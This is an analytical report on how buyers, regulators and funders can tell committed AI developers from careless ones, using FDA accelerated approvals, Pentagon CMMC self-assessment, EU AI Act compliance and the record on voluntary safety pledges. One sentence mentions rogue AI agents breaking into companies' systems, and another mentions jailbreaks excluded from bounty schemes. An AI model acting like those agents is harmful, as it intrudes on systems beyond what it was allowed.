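A buyer that insists on a track record never gives a new company the chance to build one. Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) tested this problem in a laboratory game in which suppliers competed on price and quality. Some ways of rewarding past performance kept new suppliers out, but others increased both entry and quality without raising the buyer's costs. One way to do this is to give newcomers a fairly good starting score, which they keep only if they perform well. A buyer of AI that used this approach would be trusting new developers before they had earned it, so it would be safer to limit them to work where a failure would do little harm.

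A record can also go out of date when different people take charge. In the IMF staff's 2002 analysis, countries whose government changed during a programme faced about two more prior actions than others. The staff suggested that the IMF knew less about a new government's commitment and wanted evidence of it, even though a new government was probably more willing to reform. It would likewise be reasonable for a buyer to ask an AI developer with a new chief executive or controlling shareholder to show that it still runs the tests its previous leaders promised, instead of relying on its old record.

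The greatest difficulty with judging AI developers by past conduct is that the stakes may rise far above any in their record. Suppose a developer that cares only about profit expects a good reputation to bring it 100 in future business. It will keep promises that it could break for a gain of 20, perhaps for years. If launching a model before its safety tests are complete would then earn the developer an extra 300, it will break its promise and accept the loss of its reputation. Until then, its record would look the same as a committed developer's.

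A longer record of small sacrifices would not help an observer tell these two developers apart. The observer would need to find a past occasion when the developer gave up something close in value to what it would gain by breaking its word now, for example by delaying a launch and letting a rival get ahead. If there has been no such occasion, the record shows only that the developer keeps promises when it has little to lose by doing so. A deposit set as a share of the developer's revenue would partly make up for this missing evidence, because the deposit would grow along with the temptation to break the promise.

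## Whether completed work tells more than a promise

A buyer that cannot judge a developer by its record can ask for finished safety work before paying. Many sceptics of pledges prefer this, because a developer can easily promise a test and never run it, but would find it much harder to fake convincing results.

Finished work is better evidence than a promise only when the expected penalty for breaking the promise is too small to deter a careless developer. In the earlier example, a contract is worth 100, and the required work costs the careful developer 40 and the careless one 120, so only the careful developer would do it. If the buyer accepts a promise instead, the careless developer can sign, skip the work and risk a penalty of 150. If the buyer catches one cheat in five, the expected penalty is 30, so the careless developer expects to gain 70 by signing, and the buyer can't tell it from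 the careful one. If the buyer catches more than two in three, the expected penalty exceeds the value of the contract, and the careless developer declines to sign.

A promise can therefore separate committed developers from uncommitted ones as effectively as finished work does, if the buyer catches and punishes enough of those who break it. A requirement for finished work, like any other requirement, doesn't separate them if it is too easy to meet.

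The US drug regulator, the Pentagon and scientific journals all relied on promises, and later tried to get at least some of the work done in advance.

### Drugs sold before the final trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires proof that a drug helps patients before it can be sold. Since 1992 it has also granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious illnesses on weaker evidence, such as a shrinking tumour. In return, the manufacturer promises to run a confirmatory trial, which tests whether the drug helps patients live longer or feel better. The company can sell the drug in the meantime.

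HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, of which 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of these trials were not yet due, but 35 of the 104 approvals had at least one late trial, and four had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late.

A study in *JAMA Health Forum* better shows how often companies met their deadlines. According to the medical news site HCPLive, it covered 177 required trials, of which 100 were complete or due by September 2021. Of those, 54 were late. Companies had finished 27 of the late trials, typically about a year after the deadline, as ConsultantLive reports. Another 24 were still unfinished, typically 1.8 years past the deadline. Most companies therefore did the work eventually, but more often than not they did not do it on time.

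The study could not identify the reasons for the delays. BioPharma Dive, reporting on the inspector general's findings, names changes in the standard of care and in the drug's ownership as major causes. Either could delay a sincere company. If doctors adopt a better treatment halfway through a trial, the trial may be comparing the drug with a treatment they no longer use.

Early approval can also make the promise harder to keep. In *Towards a coordinated approach for managing accelerated patient access*, a report on an international workshop, regulators point out that patients may not want to join a trial that could assign them an inferior treatment. They have even less reason to join once their doctor can prescribe the new drug. Difficulty also seems to vary by disease. About 46% of the cancer trials were late, compared with 93% of the trials for other conditions, although there were only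 about 16 of those. The companies running the other trials are unlikely to have been so much less sincere.

But companies also had a reason to delay their trials. Suppose a drug earns 100 a year, its trial has a 40% chance of showing no benefit, and the FDA would withdraw the drug if that happened. Each year of delay then protects 40 in expected sales. According to AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

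The FDA also struggled to act when drugs failed their trials. In 2019 a confirmatory trial found that Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, did not work. The manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the FDA did not revoke its approval until April 2023. Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that the health department's inspector general was still warning in 2025 that the FDA had trouble withdrawing drugs that had not shown the expected benefits.

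In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before approval. Manufacturers must also report progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Requiring a trial to be under way is a compromise between accepting a promise and waiting for finished work. The median trial in the *JAMA Health Forum* study finished 3.5 years after approval, so requiring completed trials would have kept useful drugs from patients for years. A company with a trial under way has at least found hospitals and begun to recruit patients before the drug earns anything.

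The FDA has since refused approval on this ground. In March 2024 Regeneron announced that the FDA had turned down its lymphoma drug odronextamab, and that the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials. By early 2025 the company had recruited enough patients for one of the two kinds of lymphoma, and the FDA had agreed to review the drug again. The refusal seems to have sped up recruitment. Observers could infer little about Regeneron's intentions from this, because almost any company would recruit patients to get a promising drug on the market.

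*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies completed confirmatory trials of cancer drugs faster when the trials had begun before approval. This is partly because those trials had a head start. Companies that began early may also have been better organised, or more confident that the drug worked.

It is too soon to say whether the 2022 law has reduced delays, because at the usual pace, trials for the first drugs approved under it were only just finishing in 2026. Researchers will also have to account for how generous the deadlines are, since a regulator could reduce the number of late trials by allowing more time. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, a study of drugs approved on the basis of trials without a comparison group, found that the FDA gave companies more than five years for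 34.2% of confirmatory trials. An AI developer that is never late with its promised tests may likewise have negotiated easy deadlines.

### Defence suppliers that assessed themselves

Since 2016 the Pentagon has required suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, such as controls on who can log in. For years it mostly relied on self-attestation, meaning a supplier's own statement that it complies. Unlike a drug company's promise to run a trial later, that statement is about measures the supplier was supposed to have already.

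In 2019 DoD OIG, the Pentagon's inspector general, selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and examined the security controls at nine of them. Contractors had not consistently applied measures such as multifactor authentication, and the military had no process for checking whether they had, according to Inside Defense. DoD OIG did not choose the companies at random, so the findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry. In a 2022 audit, DoD OIG found further gaps and blamed contracting officers for not verifying compliance.

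John Ellis, the director of the Pentagon's own assessors, said in Synack's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* that three-quarters of the 220 contractors they assessed over three years had failed to put basic controls in place. Those 220 may not be typical of the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the Pentagon. Still, with a failure rate that high, a buyer could not safely treat a supplier's statement as evidence of good security.

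Some suppliers probably lied, but others seem to have misjudged themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that self-assessed scores have been rising. Yet in a survey by the consulting firm CyberSheath, described by Cybersecurity Dive, only two-thirds of contractors that submitted a score in 2026 were very or extremely confident that it was accurate. Jacob Hill, who works for a company that helps suppliers comply, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that government assessors sometimes put a contractor 100 or 150 points below its own score. The scale runs from −203 to 110, so a gap of that size could turn a near-perfect score into a negative one.

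Self-attestation can also put honest suppliers at a disadvantage. A company that pays for real security has to recover the cost in its prices, while one that only claims to be secure can bid lower. A speaker at an event that PubKGroup covered made a similar complaint about an uneven playing field.

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to solve these problems. It would make inspection a condition of some contracts. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. Those with sensitive defence information need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years, and those with the most critical information need one from the government's assessors.

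According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), contracting officers began demanding self-assessments on 10 November 2025. They were due to start asking for private assessors' certificates on 10 November 2026, and for government certificates a year later.

The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, before it began, and set up a task force to reform the programme. Contracting officers were told in a memo of 3 September to remove third-party assessments from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. By late October the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. The security requirements still apply, and the government can still inspect selected suppliers, but most suppliers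 again only have to assess themselves. The Pentagon had asked the industry whether self-assessments improve security in practice, in a list of questions published by Holland & Knight (2026).

The department's main reason for the suspension was cost. It cited estimates by the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, that certification costs a small company $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups of companies are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. Suppliers had owed the government most of the underlying work for years, so the complaints about cost may partly reflect how many had never done it.

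Capacity was also a problem for small companies. The head of a five-person company said it was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Another witness complained that the government often did not make clear which information needed protection. A company in that position could fail an inspection without being careless.

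The Pentagon might also have had too few assessors. By December 2025 it had authorised 92 private assessment firms, and GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. If suppliers had needed certificates faster than assessors could issue them, some with good security would have lost contracts because they were still waiting for assessment. Officials could have granted waivers, but GAO noted that frequent waivers would undermine the programme's purpose.

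Outside assessments seem to catch mistakes. In an industry survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had undergone one said they passed on the first attempt, although 97% had used outside help to prepare. That pass rate is much higher than among the 220 companies the government assessed, but the surveyed contractors had mostly sought certificates before they had to. If more than a third of such well-prepared companies did not pass the first time, a sincere supplier's opinion of its own security is not very reliable.

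The case against self-attestation is strong, even though some of its critics have an interest in the outcome. Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and would lose much of its purpose if the suspension became permanent, told the Pentagon that self-assessment had already failed. The government's own inspections support that claim. The False Claims Act penalizes false statements, but a supplier that expects several years to pass before anyone checks may not be much deterred. In November 2026, two related contractors agreed to pay $13 million over allegations of inaccurate assessments and other security failures going back to January 2018, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

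### Scientists who promise to share their data

Scientific journals have tried both promises and completed work with similar groups of authors. Many journals let authors state that they will share their data with anyone who asks. By the time someone asks, the journal has already published the paper, and it rarely checks whether the authors answered.

For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Mirko Gabelica, Ružica Bojčić and Livia Puljak requested data from 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share it. Only 6.8% sent the data, and the rest either refused or did not reply.

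Some of those authors may have had good reasons, such as protecting patients' privacy or doubting that a stranger needed the data. Timothy Vines and colleagues had more success with population geneticists, obtaining over half of the datasets they requested (*Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, 2013). The delivery rate therefore depends heavily on the field and on who is asking.

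The same study compared promises with completed work more directly. Some journals had no policy on data, some recommended that authors put it in a public archive, and others refused to publish a paper until the authors had done so. A recommendation made hardly any difference. The strictest policy, which also required the paper to state where the data was, raised the odds of finding the data online almost a thousandfold compared with no policy. The ratio is so large partly because very few authors archived anything when the journal had no policy.

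Authors who sincerely promise to share their data can also become unable to do so. In a later study of 516 papers between 2 and 22 years old, Vines and colleagues found that the odds that a dataset still existed fell by 17% a year. Researchers change jobs and lose old computers, but data already in a public archive survives. Finished work therefore protects a buyer from suppliers who become unable to keep a promise, as well as from those who never meant to.

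Medical journals introduced a similar rule for clinical trials. Researchers had sometimes left disappointing trials unpublished, or changed what a trial was measuring after seeing the results. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if it was in a public register. New trials had to be registered before the first patient joined, and trials already under way had to be registered by September 2005.

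Researchers responded quickly. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the American register ClinicalTrials.gov, reported that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. Registration takes little time, and a researcher who skipped it could lose the chance to publish in a leading journal. Nearly any researcher would register under those conditions, so registration is weak evidence of a researcher's honesty.

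Editors did not always enforce their own rule. For *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials. They found no registration for 28%, and another 14% had been registered only after the trial was over. Fewer than half had been registered in time with a clear statement of the main outcome. Although the researchers on those trials had completed the required step, 31% of the trials had a different main outcome in the published paper.

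American law also requires many trials to report their results on the same register within a year of completion. Nobody can demand those results before the trial begins, so the law has to rely on researchers to report them later. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government could have imposed fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

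### After the work is finished

A gatekeeper that demands finished work will nearly always get more of it, because it turns away anyone who has not done it. If a journal rejects every paper without archived data, all the papers it publishes will have archived data, even if every author resents sharing it. This helps people who need the data, but it is not evidence that the journal's authors are more committed than those at other journals.

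Finished work is also evidence only about the past. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, described compliance as a "point in time check". A supplier can pass an inspection in March and switch off an inconvenient control in April. To address this, CMMC would have required suppliers to confirm every year that they still complied, so the Pentagon would have relied on self-attestation between inspections. Similarly, a government can repeal a law it passed as a prior action for an IMF loan.

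Some work is much harder to undo than other work. A manufacturer can't erase a trial's finding about whether a drug saves lives, and a dataset in a public archive no longer depends on the people who made it. Security controls, by contrast, need constant upkeep. AI safety work includes both kinds. A published test of a model remains informative about that model, though it may not apply to the next version. But a safety team can lose its budget, and a developer can weaken its filter for dangerous requests without customers noticing. A buyer that wants lasting protection should therefore give more weight to work that the developer cannot reverse alone, such as giving test results to an outside body that will publish them.

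Finished work can't cover everything a buyer wants. An AI developer can test a model before release, but it can only promise to withdraw the model if people discover a serious danger later. This kind of promise would reveal the most about the developer's commitment because withdrawal would be expensive, but the buyer can't require the developer to carry it out in advance.

A gatekeeper might learn more about companies' commitment by watching what they do after it lifts a requirement. The suspension of CMMC is a rough example. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of contractors surveyed by Redspin were still working towards certification or already had a certificate, while 21.9% had delayed it or slowed down considerably. At first sight, most of them wanted good security for its own sake.

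But Redspin sells these assessments, and its respondents may be unusually interested in them. Many contractors had already spent most of the money, and some probably expected the requirement to return. Others still had to meet the requirement, because large defence companies can demand certificates from their suppliers. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said that the companies above them had paused their requirements. Some contractors that slowed down may also have cared about security but been short of money. To separate these motives, the Pentagon would need to know which suppliers kept up their security after every customer had stopped asking for it.

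## Which AI developers the existing conditions keep out

The conditions AI developers faced in 2026 did little to keep out careless companies. Most large Western developers accepted the European Union's terms, and neither the American nor the British government could block a release. The most expensive refusal of the year was by a company that would not lift restrictions its customer wanted removed.

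### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties. The law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents and loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

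The Act states these duties broadly. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which describes one way to meet them. Two of its chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

A company that signs the safety chapter makes ten commitments. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the company must write a safety framework, confirm it before launching a model and notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must then reassess the risks at set points. Under another commitment, the company must decide who manages each risk and who checks that they do so properly. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the Commission's *Risk responsibility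 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

Signing adds much less than all this work, because the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Those companies must report their own safety measures and explain how these satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. The European Commission's *Article 101* says the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the first companies to sign could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

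Suppose following the Code costs a developer 5 more than the law requires, but explaining a different approach to the Commission would cost it 15. A careful developer saves 10 by signing. So does a careless developer that plans to skip some of the safety work, and the lighter scrutiny may help it hide what it skipped. But signing also gives the AI Office a detailed list of promises to check. Signing costs the careless developer more than the careful one only if the AI Office checks those promises often enough.

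Signing required especially little of developers in the first year. The European Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. A developer could therefore sign in August 2025 and decide later whether to implement the commitments.

### Who signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed any of it.

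Not all 21 companies on the list took on demanding safety work. The list includes small firms such as Pleias in France, and the safety chapter doesn't apply to companies that aren't developing one of the most advanced models. Most of the companies it does apply to have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signing is therefore weak evidence that any one of them is especially committed to safety.

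Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also argued that the Code went further than the AI Act.

xAI objected to the copyright rules too, but it accepted the safety chapter. Meta could have done the same, so its refusal is some evidence that it disliked the safety terms. The evidence is weak, because Meta had been quarrelling with European regulators for years over other matters. In 2024 it withheld AI models that could process images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, when the main dispute was about privacy. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, which dealt with severe risks.

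Releasing open-weight models doesn't fully explain Meta's refusal either, because Mistral also releases them and it signed. Open release does make some safety promises harder to keep, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list, although Zhipu.ai signed at Seoul. These developers may do too little business in Europe to want a closer relationship with its regulator. American politics had less effect on who signed. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, yet most of the largest American developers did.

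### What the Commission can do to a developer that breaks the rules

The Act lets a developer launch a model without the Commission's permission, whereas a new drug needs approval before it can be sold. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

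A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days' revenue. For OpenAI, which had revenue of roughly $13 billion in 2025, that would be about $390 million, far more than the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. But a careless developer might risk the fine to launch a month before a rival, especially if it thought the Commission was unlikely to notice. Losing the European market would hurt the developer much more than the fine.

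The Commission tries informal talks with developers before it uses these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks.

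Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The report describes the 30 or so companies' replies as being about safety and security, and notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

Companies that signed still faced questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That month, three civil-society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and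 computing power.

Regular verification would make staying signed up to the Code more informative about a developer's commitment. Careless developers that expected the AI Office to discover skipped work would have a reason to withdraw that careful developers would not have.

### Tests by governments

A developer can release a model in the United States or Britain without passing a government test. Officials in the American review described earlier can examine a model for up to 30 days but have no authority to approve or block its launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

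The review also concentrates on one danger, models' hacking abilities, and the White House finalised it a few weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A model could do well in a hacking test and still help someone make a biological weapon.

The American review lasts at most thirty days, and a developer can use that time to finish its own tests or prepare the launch. It therefore doesn't impose the compulsory month's delay that might separate careful developers from careless ones. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the terms or a record of each review, customers and other outsiders can't distinguish a developer that gave officials a month from one that gave them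 three days.

The government's main testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 CAISSI hired a director and lost him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research.

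Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials there might soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money. Either way, a developer's participation means less to the public if nobody publishes the results.

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, also tests models by agreement with their developers. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but neither institute could have stopped either launch.

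Governments can test a model without the developer's help if anyone can download its weights. In 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model can therefore appear in a government report even if its developer did not volunteer. The American review, by contrast, concerns American models, so a foreign company's absence from it is weak evidence of how careful that company is.

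In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems without taking part in a federal testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Such a law could greatly increase testing, but almost every developer would comply to stay in the American market, so compliance would be weak evidence of commitment.

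### Terms for selling to the American government

Federal agencies buy AI models on terms that have little to do with preventing severe harm. In July 2025 President Trump ordered them to buy only language models that meet two principles he called "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House budget office gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules to comply. A supplier must at least provide its rules on acceptable use, information about the model and a way for users to report bad answers. If it breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem, it may have to pay for removing its product.

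Large developers already write most of these documents for other customers, so they can meet the requirement with little extra work. A company might refuse because it disagreed with the administration about what counts as neutral, but its refusal would reflect its politics rather than its attitude to safety.

Security rules are more demanding. A company that offers a cloud service to federal agencies normally needs authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, which can involve an outside assessment and continuing checks. Companies with a large security staff can prepare for this much more easily. A small, careful developer may have to sell through a bigger company's cloud service, so whether a developer can meet the requirement itself depends partly on its size.

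The price of a federal contract is a poor guide to what a developer would do to win it. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1, presumably in the hope of later sales or a better reputation with other customers.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for many agencies, proposed terms that would have required AI suppliers to use American AI systems and to let agencies use them for any lawful government purpose. The first rule would exclude foreign developers however careful they were. The second could exclude a developer that wanted to forbid some lawful uses, and the Pentagon had just had a dispute with a supplier over such restrictions.

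### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was one of four developers that each won a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million in 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

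The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. Commanders also did not want to discover during an operation that a supplier's rules prevented them from using a tool they relied on.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and an AI model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

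Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept. He threatened to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries, or to use emergency powers to compel it to cooperate. Anthropic refused, and about an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March.

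OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using AI to direct autonomous weapons independently. It planned to enforce these limits through existing law and through technical controls it would run itself. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance.

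Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended Trump's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, issued under a different law. Anthropic was then excluded from Pentagon contracts but could sell to other agencies while the cases continued. It kept talking with the administration, and CNA lists it among the companies that met officials on 3 December 2026 to discuss the White House Accord.

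Refusing the buyer's condition put some of Anthropic's business at risk. A developer that did not care about the two limits would have lost nothing by dropping them, so the refusal is evidence that Anthropic did care. The award itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which the company put at an annualised $14 billion in February 2026. Even the full $200 million was only about 1.4% of a year's sales. The threatened label was a greater danger, because it could stop other defence suppliers from using Claude in their military work.

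Anthropic may also have gained from refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's app rankings within days, and some employees might have left if the company had given in. An observer would have to subtract these benefits from Anthropic's losses to judge how much it was willing to give up.

The refusal is also evidence about only two limits, not safety measures in general. In the same week, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A company can accept a large loss to keep one promise and still withdraw another that has become inconvenient, so a buyer should look for a decision in which the company accepted a loss for the kind of safety the buyer needs.

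OpenAI's acceptance does not show that it was careless, either. Its managers may have believed that elected governments should decide how to use military technology, or that technical controls would protect people better than a contract clause. The Pentagon's condition sorted the two companies by whether they insisted on a contractual veto over lawful uses. If other agencies adopt the same condition, they will tend to lose the suppliers that care most about such limits, whether or not those suppliers are the safest in other ways.

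### Money that comes with safety terms

Funders have more freedom than government departments to choose whom they support and on what terms. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money, because OpenAI's other backers had already pledged up to $1 billion.

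A board seat could in principle separate committed developers from careless ones, because a careless company would have more reason to fear a director who could see its plans and object to them. But Karnofsky had only one vote among several, so a careless company might have accepted him to get the funder's money and good name. OpenAI's acceptance was therefore weak evidence of commitment. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to people working at OpenAI. The funder may have learned more about the company through these ties than from the grant terms, but they also made it harder for the funder to judge the company impartially.

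The seat was more useful for influencing OpenAI later, but it had limits there too. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when the stakes were far lower than they later became. One grant can't show whether he made OpenAI safer, because nobody knows what the company would have done without him. To find out whether such terms work, researchers would need to compare similar developers funded with and without them, and allow for funders' tendency to offer money to companies they already trust.

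Some funders pay for safety work directly. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power for work on keeping AI systems under control. These grants can produce useful research, but recipients give up little by accepting them, because the funder covers the costs. To learn about a developer's commitment, a funder would have to ask for something the grant did not cover, such as a promise to delay a release if researchers found a serious fault.

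When raising money, a developer may set the safety terms and ask investors to accept them. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company but can choose a majority of its board. Its investors therefore accept that the trustees might one day appoint directors who would delay a profitable product. A company that cared only about profit would have less reason to create such a trust. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so it restrains the company only while enough of them are willing to keep it.

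## Whether AI developers have kept their safety pledges

Most leading AI developers have signed at least one voluntary safety pledge, and several of those promises have since come due. Developers have often published the documents they promised, but they have been less reliable about promises that would take computing power or time away from their products.

### The White House commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 contain eight promises, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated images and sound. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

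Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The commitments don't define what counts as keeping them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. Two people guessing would have agreed on about half, so many of the scores depended on judgement. The whole team discussed the disputed ones.

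OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The average in the published results is 53.3%, although the abstracts of the paper's different versions give 52%, 53% or 54%.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three available points.

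Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its weights well but say nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories develop few models of their own and have little to protect. High scores can also mislead. The average score for marking AI-made images and sound was 92.2%, partly because half the companies had no models that generate either and got the points automatically.

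OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington Post* report that the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. A company can publish a truthful account of its tests without revealing that they could not have delayed the release.

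The promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws was so vague that a company could keep it with little effort. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a reward scheme might comply even if it excluded many problems with the models themselves. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes all excluded jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

The study also can't show whether signing changed companies' behavior, because it covers only companies that signed and has no scores from before 2023. For example, every signatory described its models' capabilities, but a company would do that anyway to attract customers.

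Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The early signers may have scored higher because they were large developers with staff to write reports, rather than because they were more committed. The White House had approached the large developers first, and six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Those six averaged 74.4%, while the seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%.

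### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was easier to check because it had a deadline, 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that ten of the original sixteen signatories had published one by early 2025, counting a draft from xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing.

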